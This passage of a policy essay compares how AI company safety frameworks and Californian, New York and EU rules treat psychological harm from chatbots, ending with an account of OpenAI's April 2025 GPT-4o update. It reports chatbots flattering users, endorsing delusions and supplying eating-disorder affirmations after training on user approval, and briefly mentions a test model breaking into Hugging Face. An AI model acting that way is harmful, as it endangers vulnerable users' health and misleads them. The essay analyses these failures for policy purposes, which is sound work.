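These measures make sense for political propaganda, which can come from many sources and affect people who never use ChatGPT. They are less relevant when a chatbot tells a user his mother is spying on him. The user knows the reply comes from an AI, so a label adds nothing, and the developer can change the reply without society's help.

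In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being. It therefore considered this when it revised the framework, and chose to deal with it outside the framework. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance that it published later in 2025 are part of that work.

Restoring persuasion as a category might not help much. Persuasion means changing someone's mind, while a sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with what the user already thinks. A test of how well a model wins over people who disagree with it could therefore miss sycophancy.

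### The unfinished rewrite

When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, Constantin attributed the decision to concern about Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and to a test in which an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither involved users' mental health, so there is little reason to expect the new version to cover it.

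OpenAI continued to use the existing framework in the meantime. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The company hopes eventually to require a safety case before any major reinforcement learning run. The safety case framework may or may not be the same document as the rewrite. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains, tests and monitors its models from research to release.

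No replacement for the April 2025 text appears to have come out by early December 2026. The events of that summer show how burdensome escalation can be. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, and that its new monitoring of the most capable models adds roughly 20% to the computing power they need. A company that applied the same process to psychological harm would not need the same monitoring, but it would have to accept that a bad finding could be this burdensome.

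### Google's manipulation level

Google still has a threshold for changing people's beliefs. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated to version 3.1 in April, is built around "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and "harmful manipulation".

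A model reaches Google's manipulation level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it. This must happen in high-stakes situations that Google has identified, and it must be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Read by itself, this definition could describe a chatbot that draws large numbers of users into delusions over long conversations.

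However, Google classifies manipulation as misuse. A footnote defines misuse risk as the risk that "threat actors" will use a model's critical capabilities to cause harm, so the manipulation level applies only if someone deliberately uses the model to do harm.

Suppose a cult uses a model to pose as a friend to thousands of lonely people and talk them into giving up their psychiatric medication. Google's manipulation level would cover this if the damage were large enough. Now suppose the same model, with nobody directing it, agrees with thousands of users that their medication is hiding the truth from them. The level does not cover this second case because there is no threat actor, even though the replies and the injuries could be identical.

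Another part of Google's framework deals with risks that don't require a malicious user. It covers misaligned models and models that speed up AI research, and it addresses the danger that people will lose control over AI. A sycophantic chatbot does not raise that concern if it would shut down when its developer told it to.

The main precaution that Google recommends at the manipulation level would not help such users either. It is a security standard meant to stop outsiders and insiders from stealing the model. Preventing theft matters much less when the ordinary product harms an ordinary customer than when the danger is a cult or a hostile government. Google also requires safeguards in the product itself, such as safety training and monitoring, but it judges them by how well they prevent misuse.

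Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and expects it may change substantially as research develops. It also thinks that manipulation causes harm more slowly than the other dangers and that society has workable defences against it, so the company does not recommend security measures that would seriously slow innovation.

Like OpenAI, Google ties its assessments to capability. It fully assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, and repeats the full assessment for later versions only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the earlier conclusion. If a model reaches none of the capability levels, Google treats its risk as acceptable under the framework. A model that reinforces delusions could therefore pass, and any grounds for withholding it would have to come from Google's other safety practices.

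### Google's lower tier

Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. Google gives no figures for "significant" or "severe". Of the two levels so far, one covers models that could help people with low or medium resources carry out smaller attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control.

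Google has no tracked level for manipulation or cyberattacks, though it may add levels for more risks as its analysis develops. Even if it added one for manipulation, the level would still not cover harm in ordinary use, because Google's definition of misuse requires a threat actor. To cover that harm, Google would also have to change the definition or create a new category.

When a model reaches a tracked level, Google applies safeguards in proportion to the risk and then assesses the risk that remains. An internal review must find this risk acceptable before a full public release. Google requires a safety case only at the critical levels.

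Google can hold a model back under its lower tier. That makes the tier stronger than the one some people propose for psychological harm, which would require tests and safeguards but could never stop a release. Google's framework shows that a company can cover less-than-catastrophic harm and ask for less evidence while keeping the power to stop a release.

The stealth level is also a useful precedent because Google can accept the risk of a model that has reached it if the model is very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A release can therefore depend partly on what the model tends to do, which any threshold for psychological harm would also have to measure.

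### Anthropic's narrower scope

Anthropic draws the boundary more tightly than the other two. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deliberately gives no number of deaths. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July and was still the newest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

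The policy has four thresholds:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19.
- A model has enough independence, and enough access to sensitive systems, to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
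- A model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI, energy or weapons development.

Psychological harm is very different from all four. Anthropic acknowledges that other risks matter too, but wants its safety framework to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy, which governs what customers may do, and to its research on AI's effects on society. Its researchers have studied psychological harm, as Sharma and colleagues did, but no threshold in the framework depends on such results.

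Adding psychological harm to Anthropic's policy would also have less effect than adding it to OpenAI's. Anthropic used to commit to reducing the risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations on its own.

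The main requirement is now a public Risk Report every three to six months. In it, Anthropic assesses each threat, describes its safeguards and explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide on any change of plan. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

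Anthropic commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In the second, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs. It can also choose to pause in other circumstances. So if Anthropic only added psychological harm to its list of threats, it would have to publish regular analyses of that risk, but could still decide whether to pause.

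### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish details of how they try to prevent public safety risks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

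The threshold of 50 people is far lower than OpenAI's thousands, but the words "single incident" matter more here. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes over a year, those would most naturally count as 60 incidents with one death each, and none would come close to meeting the legal definition.

Under the law, the incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list does not include deliberately encouraging someone to take their own life, which is a separate crime in California.

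Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state, generally within 15 days. These include cases where loss of control over a model causes death or bodily injury. When a chatbot gives a suicidal user a dangerous reply, its developer has not lost control of it in the usual sense. A psychotic episode without physical injury fits this category even less well.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers have since amended it to follow California's definition closely, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's. For psychological harm, the result is the same in both states.

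OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet these laws and the European code. It covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. This wording leaves out the serious injuries that California's law counts alongside deaths, but "including" suggests that harms outside these thresholds could also qualify.

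OpenAI therefore has two thresholds for severe harm, thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework and about 50 deaths in the newer document. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework reflects its own approach to the most serious risks, while the newer document sets out how it meets its legal duties. It will not release a model if the remaining risk under the newer document is unacceptable, so the lower threshold can also stop a release. Since OpenAI can use different definitions of severe harm for different purposes, the figure of thousands looks more like a choice than a technical necessity.

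### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Of the three sets of public rules, it is the most directly linked to release decisions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), companies that sign it agree to decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its "systemic risks" are acceptable. According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), they also agree to keep those risks acceptable throughout the model's life.

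The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant effect because of the models' reach, or because of foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The damage must be able to spread at scale, but the definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the damage to come from a single incident. Widespread psychological harm could in principle qualify as damage to public health.

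Under the code, companies must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The four do not explicitly include psychological harm, and manipulation is again an awkward fit. The code describes it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed for example at large populations or important decision-makers, whereas sycophancy is neither strategic nor targeted.

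OpenAI treats manipulation as a political risk. The examples in its Frontier Governance Framework are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. OpenAI has set three tiers of risk for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, which it is still learning how to assess. It also argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is reasonable for propaganda campaigns, which may be visible only across many accounts, but less convincing for delusions, because developers can already test how a model responds to them.

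Anthropic has also moved towards the European list. When it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it listed weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. It added harmful manipulation in a later summary of its commitments. Its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy still has no threshold for harmful manipulation, so the document written for regulators again covers more.

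The code is much clearer about what companies must do after someone has been hurt. They must report serious incidents involving their models to the EU's AI Office, including the death of even one person or serious harm to one person's mental or physical health. The first report is due within 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. A company must report if it reasonably suspects a causal link between its model and the harm, even if it isn't certain.

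Reasonable suspicion is a much lower standard than a court would need to award damages, and some of the cases would probably meet it. But a company can report only the harm it learns of, so a hospital admission that nobody connects to a chatbot would go unreported. OpenAI lists automated monitoring, complaints from users, regulators and the press among the ways it learns of incidents.

An incident report can prompt a company to reconsider whether a model's risks are acceptable, though it does not by itself stop a release or withdraw a product. OpenAI says a serious incident, for example, could lead it to reassess a model and update the safety report it prepares under the code. Repeated reports of psychological harm could therefore affect later decisions about a model, even though no threshold for that harm applied before release.

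### The documents compared

| Document | Bar for harm | Is psychological harm covered? | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No; persuasion removed | Safeguards before release; at the Critical level, safeguards during development or a halt |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Not by name; manipulation is listed without risk tiers | No release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
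| Google, critical levels (April 2026) | Severe harm, with no figure | Only if a threat actor uses the model to manipulate people | Safeguards, a safety case and internal approval before release |
| Google, tracked levels (April 2026) | Significant but not severe harm, with no figure | No | Proportionate safeguards and internal approval before release |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Threats to human existence or to global systems | No; left to other policies and research | Regular Risk Reports and planned safeguards; delay promised only in some situations |
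| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | No | A published framework; incident reports, generally within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Close to California's | No | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, release decisions | Large-scale damage to public health, safety, rights or society | Not by name, but a company could identify it as a systemic risk | No release unless the risk is acceptable |
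| EU Code of Practice, incident reports | Death of, or serious harm to the health of, one person | Yes, including serious harm to mental health | A report within 10 days for a death or 15 for harm to health |

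## Whether harm to one person at a time can count as severe

A conversation with a chatbot may end in one death, or very occasionally two, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands. People who want the framework to cover psychological harm can still argue from the total across all users:

1. Chatbots contribute to some deaths and grave injuries.
2. Harms to separate users of the same model should be added together.
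3. The sum could reach thousands.
4. So psychological harm can be severe in OpenAI's sense.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it would satisfy only one of OpenAI's five criteria. The requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" is a separate and probably bigger obstacle.

### Whether chatbots contribute to any deaths

The claim that chatbots contribute to some deaths is modest, because it could be true even if they do more good than harm and don't make healthy people ill. ChatGPT sent Zane Shamblin an affectionate farewell on the morning he died, and more than a billion people now use chatbots. It would be surprising if no reply had ever made the difference between a user living and dying.

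The word "contribute" is a problem because suicides usually have several causes. If a chatbot was one minor influence among ten, attributing the whole death to it exaggerates its role. Defenders of the argument can reply that a safety framework would count every victim of a biological attack, even though the attackers and their suppliers also contributed. But OpenAI asks whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with a weapon, meaning help that changes what the attacker can do. By the same standard, a suicide should count only if the person would have lived without the chatbot's replies. Some such deaths have probably occurred, but researchers can't identify them individually, so they would have to estimate the number from death rates.

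### Adding up harms to different people

Some philosophers deny that harms to different people add up. Taurek argued in *Should the numbers count?* (1977) that many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone. By the same reasoning, if 3,000 people die in 3,000 homes, no one suffers a harm greater than one death.

The objection that each case harms only one person applies equally to disasters, because a pandemic's death toll is also made up of individual deaths. Anyone who accepts a threshold of thousands of deaths for biological weapons has already agreed to add up individual deaths, and can't refuse to do so when the deaths happen in different places.

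Many ethicists take a middle position called limited aggregation. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes them as people who would save one life rather than any number of fingers, but enough arms rather than one life. On this view, harms add up only if they are close enough in size. Deaths could then be added together, perhaps along with cases of lasting psychosis, but no amount of mild loneliness would add up to a catastrophe.

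The theory behind such views is unsettled. T. M. Scanlon, a philosopher who tests moral principles by the objections individuals could raise to them, later wrote that he had been "under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, 2024). Still, a company could adopt the middle position as a rule of thumb, counting suicides and severe illness but not ordinary distress. OpenAI's definition is less strict about money. If a billion people each lost $200, the total of $200 billion would meet the threshold for economic damage, although no single loss would be grave.

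A more practical objection is that there must be some limit on which harms are added together. Over enough years, people could connect thousands of deaths with almost any widely used product, including ladders, which nobody treats as a catastrophic risk. The best answer is to add up only harms that share a cause the developer controls. People fall off ladders for many unrelated reasons, but a model trained to agree too readily has that tendency in every conversation, and its developer can change it for everyone at once.

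The total also needs a time limit, such as a year or the period a model stays in service. Otherwise, the developer of any popular model would eventually cross the threshold just by keeping it available. Unlike California's law, OpenAI's definition doesn't require a single incident, so separate deaths could be added together. But it sets no time limit and doesn't explain how to add them up.

### A 2% change in suicides

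The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what chatbots do. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Suppose that these users die by suicide at a rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, the number of deaths each year would be

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000.

If ChatGPT raised the rate by 2%, about 2,200 more people would die each year, enough to reach "thousands". Lowering it by 2% would prevent the same number of deaths.

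Either effect could come from rare events. At OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15%, about 1.8 million of the 1.2 billion users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. An extra 2,200 deaths a year is about 42 a week, or one for every 43,000 of those people. It is equally easy to imagine a chatbot tipping that small a share of them towards death or keeping that share alive.

No current study could detect either change. In a trial the size of the four-week British one, researchers would expect about 0.014 suicides, or one in every 70 or so such trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2% change, they would need to follow roughly 440 million people in each of two groups for a year, or nearly three-quarters of all ChatGPT users.

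Death records cover far more people than any trial, but they lack a comparison group. Chance alone would usually move a total of 108,000 deaths by only a few hundred, so an extra 2,200 would be noticeable if nothing else changed. But unemployment, access to treatment and the way officials record deaths also change, and nobody knows what the suicide rate would have been without chatbots. Most countries' records also don't show who used a chatbot.

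The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether chatbots cause thousands of deaths, and the lack of a visible rise in suicides doesn't rule it out. This uncertainty somewhat helps the case for including psychological harm in safety frameworks, because OpenAI requires only a plausible route to severe harm, not proof that the harm has happened. But it is equally plausible that chatbots have a large benefit, and a clumsy safeguard could lead to deaths by driving people away from a useful source of support.

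A model could be unsafe even if its net effect on suicides were zero. Suppose it contributed to 4,000 suicides a year and prevented another 4,000. A safeguard that prevented the first group of deaths without losing the benefit to the second group would still save 4,000 lives a year. In biology, OpenAI acknowledges that the same abilities can lead to cures and to weapons, but it does not subtract the patients cured from the victims of an attack. For psychological harm, too, the relevant total is the number of deaths that better safeguards could prevent, minus any they would cause.

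Injuries could reach the threshold more easily than deaths. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If ChatGPT gravely worsened the condition of one in 100 of them, it would harm 5,600 people. That rate is also only an illustration, and these cases would count only if "grave injury" includes mental illness.

### Scattered deaths and a single disaster

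Scattered deaths get less attention than a disaster, but this does not show that they matter less when the total is the same. Zeckhauser, in *Economics of Catastrophes*, observes that thousands of people die every day without anyone calling it a social catastrophe, because people do not link the deaths in their minds. A plane crash near Pittsburgh that killed about 130 people in 1994 did count as a social catastrophe.

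*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines one risk as more catastrophic than another if both have the same expected number of deaths but the first spreads the possible death tolls further apart. Suppose the American president and vice president both have to fly, and each flight has a 1% chance of crashing. If they fly together, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they fly separately, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way, but flying together is more catastrophic.

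Most people apparently do not avoid the more catastrophic option. In 13 of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, people preferred it. In three they avoided it, and three were mixed. But the choices were hypothetical and usually involved fewer than 1,000 lives, and the wording could reverse the answers. In one example, about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose to gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the certain outcome when the same options were described in terms of lives saved. Such surveys are weak evidence about what a safety policy should do, but they do not support the idea that the public thinks deaths matter more when they happen together.

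Deaths linked to chatbots are also less independent of one another than they look. Suppose a new model is equally likely to raise or lower suicides among its 1.2 billion users by 2%. The expected change is zero, but the actual result would be about 2,200 more or fewer deaths. If each user's risk varied separately, the increases and decreases would largely cancel out. By Rheinberger and Treich's definition, giving everyone the same model is therefore more catastrophic than giving them many unrelated products with the same average risk, even though the victims die in different places.

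Disasters can also do damage beyond the deaths they cause. Rheinberger and Treich discuss a thought experiment by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compares 200 certain deaths with a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein would prioritize the second risk, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would be much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. A society that lost so many people might be unable to feed or govern the survivors.

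The risk of societal collapse is a good reason to treat the worst pandemics as a special case, but it does not justify a threshold of thousands of deaths, since a large country can lose several thousand people without collapsing. Defenders of a narrow framework can answer that the threshold is only a minimum and that weapons could kill far more people. OpenAI warns that a new biological agent could kill millions, whereas even a 10% rise in suicides among ChatGPT's users would mean about 11,000 additional deaths a year. That difference is a good reason to give weapons more attention, but 11,000 deaths would still be a severe harm.

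Spreading deaths across many families does not always reduce the suffering of survivors. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling on a family of four who must fly and know that one of four planes is defective. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up, but if they all take one plane, there is almost no chance that some of them will survive to grieve for the others. Suicides spread across thousands of families leave bereaved relatives in every one.

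A tiny risk to each user can't justify treating scattered harm differently from a pandemic, because a pandemic can pose an even smaller one. Spread evenly, 2,200 extra deaths would add less than two in a million to each ChatGPT user's yearly risk of death, which many people might accept in return for a useful product. A pandemic that had a one-in-10,000 chance of happening and would kill one person in 1,000 would add only one in 10 million to each person's risk. Chatbot risk is also spread unevenly, and the users most likely to be harmed may be the least able to judge it.

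### A withdrawn drug and a pandemic

The clearest practical difference is how harm grows while people are working out what is happening. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 2004, after about five years on sale, when a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Estimates of the extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States were in the tens of thousands. The victims fell ill one at a time, and because heart attacks are common anyway, their doctors had little reason to suspect the drug. Few people would deny that the total harm was severe.

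Merck could stop selling Vioxx, and most patients could switch to another painkiller, but nobody could withdraw the virus that causes COVID-19. It had spread to many countries before governments understood the danger, and hospitals became so full that patients with other illnesses suffered too.

A week's delay in withdrawing a harmful drug adds about a week's worth of harm. Early in a pandemic, each infection leads to others, so if cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. Harm from chatbots grows more like harm from the drug, because one user's delusion does not normally spread to other users. It is therefore less likely than a pandemic to make society collapse, and developers have more time to correct course.

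Researchers detected the danger of Vioxx with a trial of about 2,600 people because the drug doubled the risk of a fairly common event. A 2% change in suicides would be far harder to detect, so a harmful chatbot could stay in use for years without producing a comparable signal. Developers who look for dangerous replies can find them much sooner than they can detect a change in death rates.

### Whether the harm is instantaneous or irremediable

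Whether psychological harm meets the last of OpenAI's five criteria depends on which outcome has to be instantaneous or irremediable.

If the outcome is one person's death, it easily meets the criterion, because death is immediate and irreversible. But the same is true of every fatal accident, so this reading would exclude hardly anything that kills people. If the outcome is instead the total of several thousand deaths, psychological harm probably doesn't meet the criterion, because the deaths would accumulate over months and the developer could change or withdraw the model in the meantime.

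The second reading fits the purpose of the criterion better. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains a similar test by noting that some risks give little warning before they fully materialise, so developers may have no time to react. A death is irreversible, but it can also give developers a warning that helps them prevent further deaths.

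Whether the deaths reach the thousands depends on how quickly the developer acts. In the suicide illustration, a 2% rise adds about six deaths a day. If OpenAI took a month to find and fix the fault, there would be about 180 extra deaths, and if it took a year, about 2,200. GPT-4o was available in ChatGPT for most of the period between May 2024 and February 2026, so a fault could plausibly last that long.

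A company can't correct a fault it hasn't noticed, and the statistics described earlier would not reveal a rise of this size. Anyone who argues that a developer can correct its model between deaths therefore has to show that the developer is likely to notice the problem in time, for example by checking how the model replies in real crises. Correction is also much harder if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because other people can keep running their own copies after the developer withdraws it. Psychological harm from such models is therefore closer to irremediable.

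In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of irreversibility. A harm can be irreversible because it takes away future choices, in which case it is worth paying something now to keep those choices open while people learn more. It can also be irreversible because it destroys something distinctive that money or a substitute can't replace, such as a species. Sunstein drew the same distinction in *Irreversibility* (2010) and noted that the concept also plays a large role in public health and medicine.

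A suicide is irreversible mainly in the sense that a life is irreplaceable. The company that runs the chatbot still has most of its choices and can retrain the model the next day. Sunstein thinks that the loss of future choices justifies spending more on precautions, but that the loss of something irreplaceable does not by itself suggest a particular policy. So death's finality is a strong reason to prevent suicides, but not a reason to use the same process as for a pandemic.

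Users' emotional reliance on a model may limit a company's choices, as OpenAI found when it tried to remove GPT-4o. A developer has more freedom before release, because users have not yet become attached to the model. That greater freedom is a better argument for testing early than the claim that thousands of scattered deaths are instantaneous.

### Safety without a minimum death toll

Psychological harm could also count as a safety problem even if it doesn't affect thousands of people. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues for this using system safety, an approach engineers developed for industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Under this approach, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm, and the size of a risk depends on both how likely and how serious the harm is. Engineers have usually concentrated on physical harm to people, property and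 the environment. Fearnley and colleagues would include psychological harm as well.

They would not add systemic harms, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. These develop slowly, depend on politics and culture, and are hard to test for by looking at a model's output. Including them could also stretch "safety" to cover almost everything people value. They consider psychological harm more manageable because researchers can already assess distress and mental health.

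Fearnley and colleagues base part of their case on laws covering social media, which they treat as a precedent for AI. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia passed a law in 2024 to keep children under 16 off social media. These laws show that governments can regulate psychological risk, but not that the evidence about chatbots is as strong as the evidence about social media. Some of the social media evidence is uncertain, and the two products work differently.

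Fearnley and colleagues also give examples of psychological harm from AI. Google's Gemini replied to a homework-style question by calling the user a burden on society and asking them to die. In tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, chatbots promoted eating disorders in response to 23% of prompts, some of which used phrases such as "thinspiration". Less obviously, if an automated telephone assistant in British healthcare takes all the easy patients, clinicians may see only the difficult ones and burn out faster. These examples show several ways that harm could happen, but not how often it does.

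To show that existing methods could work, they draw a "bow-tie" diagram for an abusive reply. The reply is the knot in the middle. The left side shows its causes and measures to prevent it, such as testing the model with hostile prompts. The right side shows its consequences and measures to limit the damage, such as restricting how much a person can use the chatbot. The method suits a single bad reply better than a delusional spiral, in which each reply is friendly and only slightly worse than the last, so there may be no obvious reply to put in the middle.

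Their definition of psychological harm includes temporary frustration, sadness and anger as well as lasting damage, although a system can cause some of these and still be safe if the risk is acceptable. That flexibility is useful for designing a product, but adding up every frustrating conversation would make a threshold meaningless. A framework would need a definition limited to harms such as suicide, serious self-harm and lasting illness.

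The proposal does not mention catastrophe thresholds, so it can't show that psychological harm belongs in a framework written for catastrophes. But it does show that taking the problem seriously doesn't require the argument from total harm. An aircraft maker treats a faulty part as a safety issue without waiting for thousands of deaths.

The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping the frameworks narrow. It would reserve them for risks with four features, similar to OpenAI's criteria: danger beyond that of existing tools, severity, a credible route to harm, and sudden or irreversible effects. Companies already manage many other risks in ordinary ways, and the Forum says the most severe ones need extra scrutiny. It compares this to how governments treat disasters separately from other risks. Britain's National Risk Register, for example, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than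 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

The Forum also argues that countries broadly agree about dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, while culture shapes how people see some other AI risks. Culture may shape views of emotional attachment to a chatbot, but hardly views of suicide. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so it has an interest in limiting what its members must do, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest. The Forum also doesn't claim that harms outside the frameworks are unimportant. It expects developers to look for new risks in how people use their models and to judge those risks by the same four features. Psychological harm could meet the tests of severity and credibility, but it is weakest on suddenness, because it is much more like the harm from Vioxx than from COVID-19 in that respect.

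In a later paper, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, two of the York researchers describe how the meaning of "safety" has expanded to include both new kinds of harm and milder ones (Fearnley and Habli, 2025). They take no position on whether this is progress. A wider meaning can make developers state which harms they have considered, but if everything is a safety issue, the word no longer helps people make decisions.

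The milder harms they mean include low mood and reduced emotional well-being. They note that traditional safety engineering already covered severe psychological injury, such as trauma, along with death. A developer that counts suicides and lasting psychosis as safety harms is therefore using "safety" in close to its traditional sense, even if it keeps those harms out of a framework for catastrophes.

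## Whether release decisions should depend on these harms

A developer that treats psychological harm as a safety problem still has to decide what to do about a bad test result. It could stop the release, release the model with added safeguards, or pass the result to a team that works under different rules. These choices roughly match the three positions: full inclusion in the frontier safety frameworks, a lower tier within them, and a separate process.

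### Who supports each position

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not adopted full inclusion. OpenAI came closest in May 2025, when it promised in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) to treat "model behavior issues as launch-blocking like we do other safety risks". This covers personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (making things up). On paper, a problem with how a model behaves can stop a launch, just as a dangerous result in weapons testing would. But OpenAI made the change to its ordinary launch reviews, and it published no threshold and added no category to its Preparedness Framework.

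Google's tracked levels are the closest existing equivalent to a lower tier, though Google has not applied them to psychological harm. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues offer some indirect support for this position, since they would treat psychological harm as a safety risk and judge it by how likely and how serious it is.

The Frontier Model Forum's argument for narrow frameworks supports handling these harms through a separate process. Anthropic does this in practice, through its usage rules and its research on society. Few people on any side object to testing, but the sides disagree about who should be able to stop a release and on what evidence.

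### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update provides a real decision to check these positions against. Between May 2024 and April 2025, the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For each, it typically tried many small training changes separately, then combined them. During reinforcement learning, it scored the model's replies with several reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply.

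The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This fits the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which training makes a model more sycophantic when raters score agreement higher than correction.

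OpenAI then tested the combined model, and its offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts rather than real users, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

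Expert testers also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some were worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI had good numbers for the update but also a vague unease about it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

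The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this fault. It measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to win thumbs-up ratings, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. A user whose delusion the model had endorsed might well have been among the most satisfied in the test, so a larger test of the same kind would not have helped. Willison (2025) quotes an earlier OpenAI statement admitting that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

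OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. According to VentureBeat (2025), users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

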